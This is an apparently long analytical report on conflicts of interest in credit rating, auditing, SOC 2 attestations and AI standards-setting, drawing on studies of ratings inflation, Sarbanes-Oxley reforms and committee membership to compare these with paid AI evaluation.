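Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse where competition was high. Fitch's share was also unrelated to growth in borrowing and to several measures of profit. But industries can differ in ways nobody has measured, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) reopened the question with controls for such differences.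 Becker and Milbourn's result deserves less weight than the comparison of S&P with Moody's, where both agencies rated the same bonds.

Griffin and Tang obtained data that one of the three large agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, they compared the share that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency did rate AAA. The agency's share was larger in 84% of deals, and the average adjustment over all deals was 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, an average of 42.6% of the deal could be rated AAA under the model, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. The portion that would absorb losses before AAA investors did was therefore 30.6% of the deal instead of 57.4%.

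Griffin and Tang tested several possible reasons why analysts departed from the model, including an experienced manager and insurance against losses, and none of them explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, a result that Griffin and Tang (2012) repeat in the journal version. Analysts may know useful things that a model leaves out, but if that knowledge had been behind the adjustments, the adjusted deals should have held up at least as well as the others.

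The agency also relaxed its definition of AAA. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA ratings in the sample met only its default-rate standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and its standards.

None of this shows why the analysts made the adjustments. The SEC (2008) examined all three agencies for ten months and reported that they did not always record their reasons for departing from their models. Competition is a plausible motive. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a later study of CDOs, found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

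### The defence of issuer pays

Michael Mandel defends the issuer-pays model in *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020), published by the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank. He argues that because issuers pay, everyone can see the ratings, and investors, journalists and academics can criticise them. He adds that the agencies know every boom ends and that investigators will then go through their decisions. The agencies also publish detailed methods, so outsiders can check whether the agencies followed them. Bush criticises issuer pays but agrees that it gives the agencies better information.

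Mandel's best evidence is that, among the mortgage securities and CDOs that Moody's and S&P had rated by 2006, those with higher original ratings defaulted less often over the next ten years. The agencies could still tell better securities from worse ones, even in the markets where they failed most badly.

But a pension fund that may only buy AAA bonds needs ratings to do more than rank bonds correctly by risk. If 20% of AAA securities and 60% of BBB securities defaulted, the ranking would be correct, but the fund would still lose far more than it expected. Levin put the historical expected loss on AAA investments at under 0.05%. Rules that set a bank's capital by its bonds' ratings have the same weakness, because they rely on a rating meaning roughly the same thing from year to year.

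Mandel also argues that shopping for ratings does limited harm, because most buyers want ratings from several agencies and demand higher yields when they suspect a rating is inflated. This argument is reasonable for ordinary corporate bonds, but these checks worked less well for CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. A second rating offers little protection if each agency is watching how lenient the other is.

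The strongest part of the defence of issuer pays is that investors have biases too. When a bond is first sold, they gain from a cautious rating, because it lowers the price. Once they own the bond, they want the agency to be slow to downgrade it. Regulation also gives them a reason to want inflated ratings, since a risky bond with a good rating pays well and ties up little capital. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Going back to investor pays would therefore replace one bias with another, and agencies would again have to stop people sharing ratings for free.

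### Reforms after 2008

The US Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which addressed both official reliance on ratings and the choice of rating agency. It required every federal agency to find references to credit ratings in its regulations and replace them with other standards of creditworthiness, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. If regulations no longer guarantee demand for ratings, a rating agency can lose more business when investors stop trusting it.

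Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical plan, which would stop issuers from choosing which agency first rated their mortgage securities and similar products. In the version Mandel discusses, an issuer would apply to a central body, which would pick an agency at random from an approved list and pay it a fixed rate. The issuer would still bear the cost, but an agency could not win more work by being lenient.

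Congress told the SEC to study the idea before acting on it. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report considered an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on conflicts of interest, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended a roundtable discussion. In 2019 and 2020, two SEC advisory committees were still considering how agencies should be paid. The SEC had not set up an assignment system when Bush wrote in 2022.

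Mandel objects that an agency certain of its share of the work would have no reason to do it well, and might rate too harshly so that it wouldn't have to make embarrassing downgrades later. Someone would also have to decide which agencies belonged on the list, and if the government decided, an agency might hesitate to downgrade government debt. The first objection applies mainly to a pure lottery, because the central body could instead send more work to agencies whose past ratings had proved accurate. Mandel points out, however, that measuring accuracy fairly takes a whole credit cycle.

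The European Union also let issuers keep paying for ratings and tried to limit the damage. It restricted who may own shares in agencies, made issuers of some complex products change agencies periodically, and required two ratings for some products. Bush expects these rules to work better than the American ones, but makes a legal argument and does not measure how the rules affected ratings.

Some evidence suggests that stricter supervision helps. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* examined ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016 and found that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share. But the incentive to inflate ratings remained. The SEC later alleged that Duka, who was responsible for a change to S&P's model for commercial mortgage securities, had loosened the model in breach of the agency's published criteria. S&P had won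 only one deal to rate these securities in 2010 before the change, and the SEC alleged that the higher ratings then brought in more. The reforms also did little to bring in new agencies, as the big three still accounted for 95.1% of outstanding bond ratings worldwide in 2019.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their deals, and they shopped for favorable ratings. AI developers also choose and pay their testers, so they can shop for a lenient one. SortWell's developer can also redesign the product to pass, which is welcome if it fixes a real fault. But if the developer knows which messages the tester will use, it can tune SortWell to rank those correctly without improving how it ranks others. Banks that had the agencies' software could similarly design deals to exploit whatever the software overlooked.

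Like AI assurers, rating agencies faced a trade-off between access and independence, since they learned more from issuers that were also their clients. Governments could also come to rely on AI certificates, as they did on credit ratings. If a certificate brings legal benefits, developers will want one whether or not their customers trust it.

The comparison with credit ratings fails because it is harder to tell whether an AI evaluator was right. A bond issuer either pays on time or defaults, and the agencies rated thousands of bonds on much the same scale. Jiang and colleagues could compare two agencies' ratings of one bond, Becker and Milbourn could count defaults, and Griffin and Tang could compare ratings with the agency's own model and with later downgrades. AI has no equivalent of default. Two evaluators rarely test the same version of a system for the same thing, and a harmful answer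 may be weak evidence that an evaluation was careless. Lenient AI evaluators could therefore escape notice for longer than the rating agencies did. A central body could assign ratings work by track record, but assigning AI evaluations that way would first require deciding what counts as a correct verdict.

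## What happened when accountants wrote their own auditing standards?

After the 1929 stock market crash, the US Congress required companies that sell shares to the public to have outside accountants audit their accounts. The auditor examines the company's records and states whether the accounts give a fair picture of its finances. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts a 1933 hearing at which a senator asked the accountant Arthur Carter who audited the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." POGO is an American watchdog group that wants to change how companies get their auditors.

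For most of the next seventy years, American accountants governed themselves. The SEC had the power to set auditing standards but left most of the work to the accountants' own institute, the AICPA. From 1977, firms with listed clients also reviewed one another's work every three years.

An accounting firm that reviews a rival's audits knows how auditors do poor work, but it may be lenient because other firms will review it in turn. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report at about the time Andersen's client Enron went bankrupt. The firms funded the Public Oversight Board that supervised these reviews, and in 2000 their representatives refused to pay for the board's special reviews of auditor independence.

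### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was a Texas energy-trading company that hid debts and inflated its profits until it collapsed in December 2001. Andersen was earning $25m a year from auditing Enron and another $27m from other services, and expected the total to reach about $100m, according to business professor Robert Prentice, whom POGO quotes. The other services included some of Enron's internal auditing, so Andersen was partly checking its own work.

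While auditing Enron's 1997 accounts, Andersen found $51m of problems. Correcting them would have cut the year's profit from $105m to $54m. Enron declined to make the changes, and Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Andersen later told Congress that 1997 had been an unusual year and that the sum was under 8% of Enron's normal profit. Whether $51m mattered therefore depended on whether it was compared with 1997 profit or normal profit, and Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore would expect self-interest to sway even an honest auditor's choice between the two.

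Prentice writes that the career of David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, essentially depended on Enron. The firm got only about half of one per cent of its worldwide revenue of $9.3bn from Enron, so it should have been hard to sway if reputation keeps auditors honest. After Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002 and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

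Enron is weak evidence that selling consulting compromises auditors, though it became the standard argument against the practice. Its auditor earned $25m a year from the audit alone, which could have been reason enough to keep the client happy.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In June 2002 another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted misstating its accounts by billions of dollars. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the SEC. Only two of the PCAOB's five board members may be certified accountants. The PCAOB has since inspired proposals for a similar overseer of AI auditors.

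| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes auditing standards for listed companies | A committee of the AICPA | The PCAOB, with SEC approval |
| Who checks the audit firms | Other audit firms, every three years | PCAOB inspectors, every year for firms with over 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the rest |
| Who disciplines them | The AICPA and the SEC | The PCAOB, which can fine or bar firms and individuals, and the SEC |
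| Consulting for audit clients | Mostly allowed | Mostly banned, including bookkeeping, IT system design and internal auditing, though tax advice is allowed with approval |
| How long one partner can lead an audit | Seven years | Five years |
| Who hires the auditor | Often the company's managers, in practice | An audit committee of directors who are independent of management |
| Who funds the overseer | The audit firms | Listed companies, through a compulsory levy |

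Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises accounting firms, reports in its newsletter *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) that more than 8,400 companies pay the levy. A company cannot reduce its payment by choosing a lenient auditor, and audit firms can no longer cut off the overseer's funding.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the Act did not remove the conflict. It did address all four terms of the earlier model, in which leniency is profitable when *aV* is greater than *pL*. Inspections and penalties raise the chance and cost of exposure (*p* and *L*). The consulting ban lowers the value of keeping a client (*V*), and an independent audit committee should be less likely than a manager to dismiss an auditor for reporting bad news (*a*).

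Accountants also kept more influence over the rules than the table suggests. The PCAOB began in 2003 by adopting the AICPA's existing standards and has replaced them gradually. Its independence rules are still largely the ones the AICPA wrote in the 1980s and 1990s, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in The Dig's *Auditor independence*, a newsletter by a former auditor critical of the large firms. The PCAOB added restrictions on tax services in 2005, though.

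### Did the new rules improve audits?

The evidence is strongest for inspections. Some governments, including China's, long kept PCAOB inspectors out, even though companies from those countries sold shares in the US. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors that the inspectors could reach with those they could not. The auditors they could reach warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' profits also showed fewer signs of manipulation.

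Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that the new regime reached at different times. They found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's profit announcements once its auditor came under public oversight, which suggests investors trusted the figures more. Inspections also seem to have driven out weak firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted over 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008, and found they were of lower quality than those that stayed.

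Inspection can make auditors more careful, but companies choosing an auditor may have learned less from the new inspections than from the old peer reviews. The PCAOB does not give an overall verdict on a firm, and the Act requires it to keep criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found no sign that clients treated inspection reports as a signal of quality, whereas peer review reports had carried some information.

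Firms can also prepare for the inspector instead of improving their audits. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50m penalty after senior staff obtained and used confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. It's hard to tell from inspection results alone whether audits are getting better. PCAOB staff reported that auditors had too little evidence for their opinions in 29% of the audits inspected in 2020, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. According to Gibson Dunn, former PCAOB board member Christina Ho argues that inspectors concentrate on paperwork, because deficiency rates have risen while companies have corrected their published accounts less often. She may be right, but inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, and a company corrects its accounts only if somebody finds the error.

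The evidence that consulting work compromises audits is much weaker than the Enron case suggests. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined about 3,000 companies' first compulsory disclosures of auditors' fees and found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors made more use of accounting estimates that can shift reported profits. But *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found that the link with profit-raising estimates disappeared after adjustment for company performance.

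In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) used a more direct sign of a failed audit, which was whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They compared the fees these companies paid their auditors with the fees paid by similar companies that made no corrections. Fees for IT system design and internal auditing, two services the Act banned, had no consistent link with corrections. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditors about the business. Higher fees for a broad category of "other" services were linked to more corrections. Companies choose how much advice to buy, so none of these studies is an experiment. Together they support a ban more as a way to protect the appearance of independence than as a proven way to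 prevent bad audits.

Partner rotation has a similarly mixed record. Gipper, Luzi Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used confidential PCAOB data on American audits. On average, quality did not decline as partners approached their five-year limit, and there was little evidence that a new partner's fresh perspective improved it. Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found more benefit in China, using data on the changes auditors made companies make to their draft accounts. Auditors required changes more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. One explanation is that departing partners expect a colleague to look through their work.

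Changing the partner doesn't reduce the firm's financial incentive to keep the client. Limiting how long a firm can audit the same company would reduce it. In the earlier example, a £3m client would be worth about £2m to the firm at the start of a ten-year limit and £0.8m with three years left. But a limit would also reduce the value of the firm's other clients, so the firm would have less to lose from a scandal, and a new auditor has to learn the business. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors there worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year for fees about 16% lower, and that the quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years than later. The PCAOB considered compulsory firm rotation in 2011, but the industry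 resisted, the House of Representatives voted to forbid it, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

Audit committees are independent partly on paper only. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright interviewed 30 experienced auditors for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors found committees more active and more expert than before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but many said that managers still had the main say in hiring and dismissing auditors. Some firms continued to reward partners for pleasing those managers. In a 2014 appraisal obtained by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), PwC advised an auditor to build relationships in which "the client would never want to leave PwC". One appraisal cannot show how PwC generally treats its auditors, but the advice is what we would expect when companies pay their own auditors.

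### American rules in late 2026

The structure that Congress built in 2002 is still in place, but the officials who run it are loosening parts of it. A new PCAOB standard, QC 1000, sets rules for how audit firms catch and correct their own mistakes. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed amendments to make it cheaper and less prescriptive. One would stop requiring firms with more than 100 listed clients to give an outsider a role in overseeing quality control. The SEC approved an amended standard on 2 November, to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

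Since July, PCAOB staff have generally recommended naming the client in a settled case only if the case concerns a deficient audit and either the client's problems are already public or another regulator is taking public action. Investors who don't know which company's audit led to a penalty have less reason to avoid the auditor. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The SEC has also proposed exempting most listed companies from the post-Enron requirement that an outside auditor test their financial controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026).

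Other changes could make oversight stricter. In November the PCAOB set up five specialist enforcement units. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) describes them as a way to strengthen the PCAOB's investigations. The PCAOB also plans to rebuild inspections around firms' systems of quality control. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, acknowledged that this might be tougher on firms, according to *AIA conversation with SEC leaders*, a summary by the audit industry's Center for Audit Quality.

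The independence rules have not yet changed. In May Hohl said that the PCAOB did not need its own rules on independence because the SEC was responsible for it (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026). After press reports that the SEC wanted to weaken independence, Hohl replied in June that "nothing could be further from the truth" (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). Hohl plans to update the SEC's guidance, then align the PCAOB's rules with the SEC's, and then perhaps revise the SEC's own rules, with no proposal before 2027.

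Hohl has a reasonable case for a review. Some of the PCAOB's inherited rules conflict with newer ones, and a multinational company may find only one or two large firms that can audit it and have no conflicts. But Hohl and the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, are both retired partners of EY, one of the four largest audit firms. The Dig argues that the large firms want to sell more tax services to audit clients. It also points to a newer conflict, which is that the firms have business alliances to market AI software from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which also need auditors.

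### Britain's unfinished reform

In Britain, professional bodies ran most audit regulation until the early 2000s, when the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) took over the standards and began inspecting major audits. The construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, after KPMG had audited it for 19 years and earned £29m. The government then asked Sir John Kingman to review the FRC.

Kingman reported in December 2018 that the FRC was a "ramshackle house", with weak legal powers and a partial reliance on voluntary funding from companies. It was too reluctant to confront the firms it regulated, and it had filled senior posts through informal contacts instead of open competition. Britain had moved the job outside the profession without making the new body fully independent of it. Kingman recommended replacing the FRC with a regulator established by law and funded by a compulsory levy.

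The planned successor, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, never came into being. McDougall (2026), the responsible minister, told a parliamentary committee by letter on 19 January that the government would not take the reforms forward. The letter gave three reasons: some measures would raise costs for business, audit had improved since Carillion, and parliamentary time was short. The government's press release the next day mentioned the decision in one line of its 13th paragraph, as IoD's *The Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill* noted. The abandoned bill would also have made it easier to hold directors to account for their companies' reports. Even so, it contained only a fraction of what the reviews after Carillion had proposed, according to AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*.

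Some evidence supports the claim that audit has improved. At the FRC's request, the four largest firms agreed to run their audit practices separately from their consulting businesses by 2024, without waiting for a new law. The FRC's 2026 review of the market found that audit quality was improving but uneven (Umesh, 2026, *FRC publishes ARAQ 2026, reports audit quality improving but uneven*). But the FRC was assessing the results of its own supervision. It remains the regulator, and McDougall still intends to give it a proper basis in law when parliamentary time allows. British listed companies must put their audits out to tender every ten years and change firms after twenty, which is stricter than the American rule.

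### SOC 2, where accountants still set the rules

SOC 2 is an accountants' report on how well a service company protects its customers' data. It is the report most similar to AI assurance because it covers a technology company's systems and controls rather than its accounts. A doctor's surgery might ask SortWell's developer for a SOC 2 report before sending it patients' messages. The accountant would check, for example, that former employees can no longer log in, but would not measure how many urgent messages SortWell misses.

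SOC 2 still works much as financial auditing did before 2002. The AICPA writes the criteria, the examination standards and the accountants' code of ethics, and runs the peer reviews. The PCAOB has no role because a SOC 2 report is not an audit of a listed company's accounts. The company being examined chooses and pays the accounting firm.

Software vendors now often introduce companies to their auditors. The vendors' tools connect to a company's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves time. Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC 2 report, so some refer clients to networks of accountants, often at small firms. There are dozens of these vendors, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy.

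A vendor that sends an accountant many clients has more power over the accountant than any one client does. Suppose a small firm makes $3,000 on each report and gets 100 clients a year from one vendor. A critical report might cost the firm that client's $3,000. If the report also annoys the vendor, which has promised its customers an easy pass, the firm could lose $300,000 a year.

The AICPA's ethics guidance addresses this danger. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists dependence on one vendor's referrals as a threat to independence, along with contracts that let the vendor set deadlines or sit in on the accountant's discussions with the client. Some vendors sell the software and the examination as a package and set the accountant's fee. Others use "non-disparagement" clauses, which could stop an accountant from telling the client about a problem with the tool. An accountant who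 cannot reduce a serious threat to an acceptable level should turn down the work.

Terry O'Brien, a member of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, described reports that are identical except for the client's logo. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* recounts that in 2026 an anonymous author accused the start-up Delve of producing identical SOC 2 reports and fabricating evidence. Delve disputed the claims and said the similarities came from standard templates.

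These warnings deserve some caution because the people giving them work for established firms that are losing business to cheaper rivals, and they give no figure for how many reports are poor. The vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. But the established firms' explanation is plausible because many companies want the report only to satisfy a contract. The accountant has no reason to do better work if the customer just needs a document for its files, though a customer that reads the report carefully may reject a copied one.

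The AICPA's main response is stricter peer review. Its Peer Review Board has told reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied report can look good on its own. When reviewers see warning signs such as unrealistic deadlines, they may take about five files from different partners and compare the risks, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm ignored each client's risks, the work does not meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review its completed work.

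AICPA staff planned to start contacting the reviewers of SOC 2 firms on 1 June 2026. Less than five months later, the AICPA announced a joint AI certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

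## Who writes the formal AI standards, and what do assurance firms gain by taking part?

Committees of assurance firms, developers, academics, officials and campaigners write the formal AI standards. No single profession controls the text, unlike the SOC 2 criteria, which accountants write through their own institute. Some evaluators and certifiers also publish their own standards outside these committees, such as AEF-1 and AIUC-1.

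### From proposal to publication

Suppose a British testing company wants an international standard for testing products like SortWell. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is made up of national standards bodies, so the company has to work through the UK's member, BSI, by joining its AI committee. Other countries have similar arrangements. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) describes a national committee through which companies in Luxembourg can join both international and European work on AI standards.

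If BSI's committee likes the idea, BSI can propose it to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). If enough countries agree, a working group writes a draft. ISO does not pay the group's members, but their employers usually do. A convenor leads the group and judges when it has reached consensus, which means that no important interest still has a serious objection, even if some members disagree.

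Each country's national body then comments on the draft and casts one vote. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 countries vote, 11 can block it. National bodies also ask the public for comments. BSI did so for about 2,300 drafts on all subjects in 2025, according to its *Annual Report & Accounts 2025*.

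Europe has a parallel committee, JTC 21, of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Denmark's national body runs its secretariat, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. A draft goes through a public enquiry, meetings to deal with the comments, and a final vote by national bodies. Anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry without joining a national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

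JTC 21's standards can carry more legal weight than SC 42's. The European Commission requested these standards in support of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. As of February 2026, the Commission had not yet cited any standard under the Act.

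### The rules for developers and for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that SortWell's developer wanted on its brochure, requires a company to assess and document its risks and to audit its own procedures. It sets no maximum miss rate, so the developer chooses its own target.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of all kinds of management systems. It acknowledges that certifiers' income comes from the clients they certify and that this is a potential threat to impartiality, but it does not forbid the arrangement. A certifier must identify such threats and show how it controls them, and it may not sell consultancy on management systems. If a related company has advised a client, the usual safeguard is to wait two years before certifying that client's system.

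ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for those who certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The rules cover what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take.

Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. In September 2025 UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to accreditation for 42001, with 12 more at an earlier stage. It formed a technical advisory committee and hired specialists, but it also expected certifiers to help shape how it would apply 17021-1 to AI. Certifiers could therefore influence how their own competence and impartiality were tested. UKAS may have had few other people to ask in such a new field.

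### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other public sources to identify 143 people who appeared to take part (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

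The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants are probably more likely than civil servants to mention their role online, because advertising a seat on the committee can win them work, while civil servants gain little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason why some kinds of member would be more likely than others to mention their role.

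The European Commission cites a different count. In a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no numbers or response rate, and two months earlier it had acknowledged that most experts came from industry.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultants on the campaigners' list had called themselves independent, the share from business would fall from 55% to 38%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, so outsiders cannot tell which description is fairer.

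Member lists published by some of the national committees that decide how their countries vote are firmer evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 89 members on BSI's AI committee. More than half came from industry, about one in five were academics, and two were from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

Membership is only a rough guide to influence. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Large companies can also join through their offices in several countries. One expert recalled that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. The campaigners selected these anonymous accounts, but the membership rules allow what they describe.

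None of these counts separates assurance firms from other businesses. Corporate Europe Observatory found several representatives each from Deloitte and EY, which sell both consulting and audits, and two from DEKRA, a German testing company. This shows that assurance firms take part, but not how much of the text they write.

The Commission had previously used EY to assess draft standards in other fields, but confirmed that EY would not assess the AI ones and is using its own staff instead. If EY had assessed them, it could have helped to write a standard, advised the Commission on whether to approve it, and then sold services based on it.

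Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (decision summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

### BSI on both sides

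BSI runs the committees through which Britain takes part in SC 42 and JTC 21, and it sells testing, training and certification based on the standards. In 2025 it became the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for 42001. It was also preparing to become a notified body, which would allow it to check products under the EU's AI Act, while its standards division was working on European quality-management standards for AI.

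Standards brought in £85.6m of BSI's £748.9m revenue in 2025. The two divisions that do most of its testing, certification and training brought in £601.3m, about seven times as much. Much of that came from older fields such as medical devices. BSI has no shareholders and uses its commercial income to help fund its work as the national standards body, so that work depends partly on the certification business.

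The UK Government and BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) describes a "ring fence" between the two sides:

- BSI must not run its standards work in a way that favours its commercial businesses to the detriment of that work or the people who use it.
- British standards must not discriminate between certifiers, and BSI must make all reasonable efforts to secure the same in European and international ones.
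- Government grants may pay only for standards work.
- If the two sides collaborate, BSI must offer other businesses similar opportunities, as far as competition law requires.

The memorandum is not legally binding, and BSI (2024) acknowledged that its status as the national standards body has no statutory backing. BSI's royal charter adds some protection, because it permits certification work only if that work does not prejudice its standards work.

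These rules protect rival certifiers better than they protect customers. A clause requiring a new certificate every year would not discriminate between certifiers, since it would bring all of them more business. BSI could not easily insert such a clause alone, because outside volunteers write the text and Britain has only one vote in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory looked for commercial influence and criticised the technology companies on BSI's committee, but it did not accuse BSI of steering AI standards to increase its own sales.

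### How frontier developers take part

Developers can also influence a standard before it reaches a committee. In March 2025 NIST, the US government's standards agency, began a project to write "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up the formal process. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlined one. NIST planned to submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the US in SC 42, and expected to have no more influence after that than any other contributor.

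When NIST invited comments on the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, asked in a letter for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It wanted this guidance to be based partly on its own reports about how developers manage risk, one of which covers third-party assessments. The Forum also wanted the draft to go to SC 42. If NIST and SC 42 agreed, developers' account of how outsiders should check them would become part of the starting text for an international standard.

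The technical case for separate guidance is good. A program for finding pneumonia in X-rays has a narrow purpose, while a general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody thought to test. Some of the Forum's other requests would also make testing more demanding, such as its request that experts with laboratory experience help assess biological risks.

The Forum's advice on marginal risk could have more mixed effects. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what other tools already pose. If a model gives dangerous help that three rival models already give, its marginal risk is low, and withdrawing it alone would achieve little. But if every developer uses its rivals' models as the baseline, all the models can become more dangerous in small steps without any of them failing a test.

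NIST treated the comments as public records, so outsiders can see what developers asked for. JTC 21 offers no comparable public record for its working groups, whose minutes are not public.

### What an assurance firm wants from a standard

Assurance firms gain most obviously from standards that require more checks. A testing company might argue that SortWell should be tested after every software update instead of once a year. The extra tests would bring in more fees, but they could also protect patients, because an old result may not describe the current product.

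Certifiers also have a reason to want stricter standards than their clients do, since they can certify a company against a requirement but not against a recommendation. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying often kept international AI standards at the level of recommendations, because requirements cost industry money.

Each firm also prefers criteria that fit the methods it already sells. A firm that owns 5,000 patient messages that doctors have ranked will probably want the standard to require a test on such messages. A firm that specialises in interviews and document reviews will see more merit in those. Both may be sincere, since people tend to specialise in methods they believe in.

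Established firms benefit from rules that keep out rivals. Suppose a standard requires every tester of medical AI to employ a doctor and carry £10m of insurance. The doctor might improve the tests and the insurance might compensate patients, but small firms could struggle to afford either. The remaining firms could then charge more, but developers would also find it harder to replace a strict tester, which could make those firms more honest.

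Assurance firms want steps that are cheap to verify, which usually favours laxer standards. An auditor can confirm within an hour that SortWell's developer has a written procedure for nurses to reread "routine" messages. Finding out whether nurses follow it at weekends could take several days of reading logs and interviewing staff. If the fee is the same, the firm makes more profit by checking only the document.

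Firms also want to limit their liability, and certifying that a developer followed the steps in a standard is safer for them than certifying that its product misses fewer than 5% of urgent messages. A long list of steps can look strict without showing that the product works. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process and that this makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

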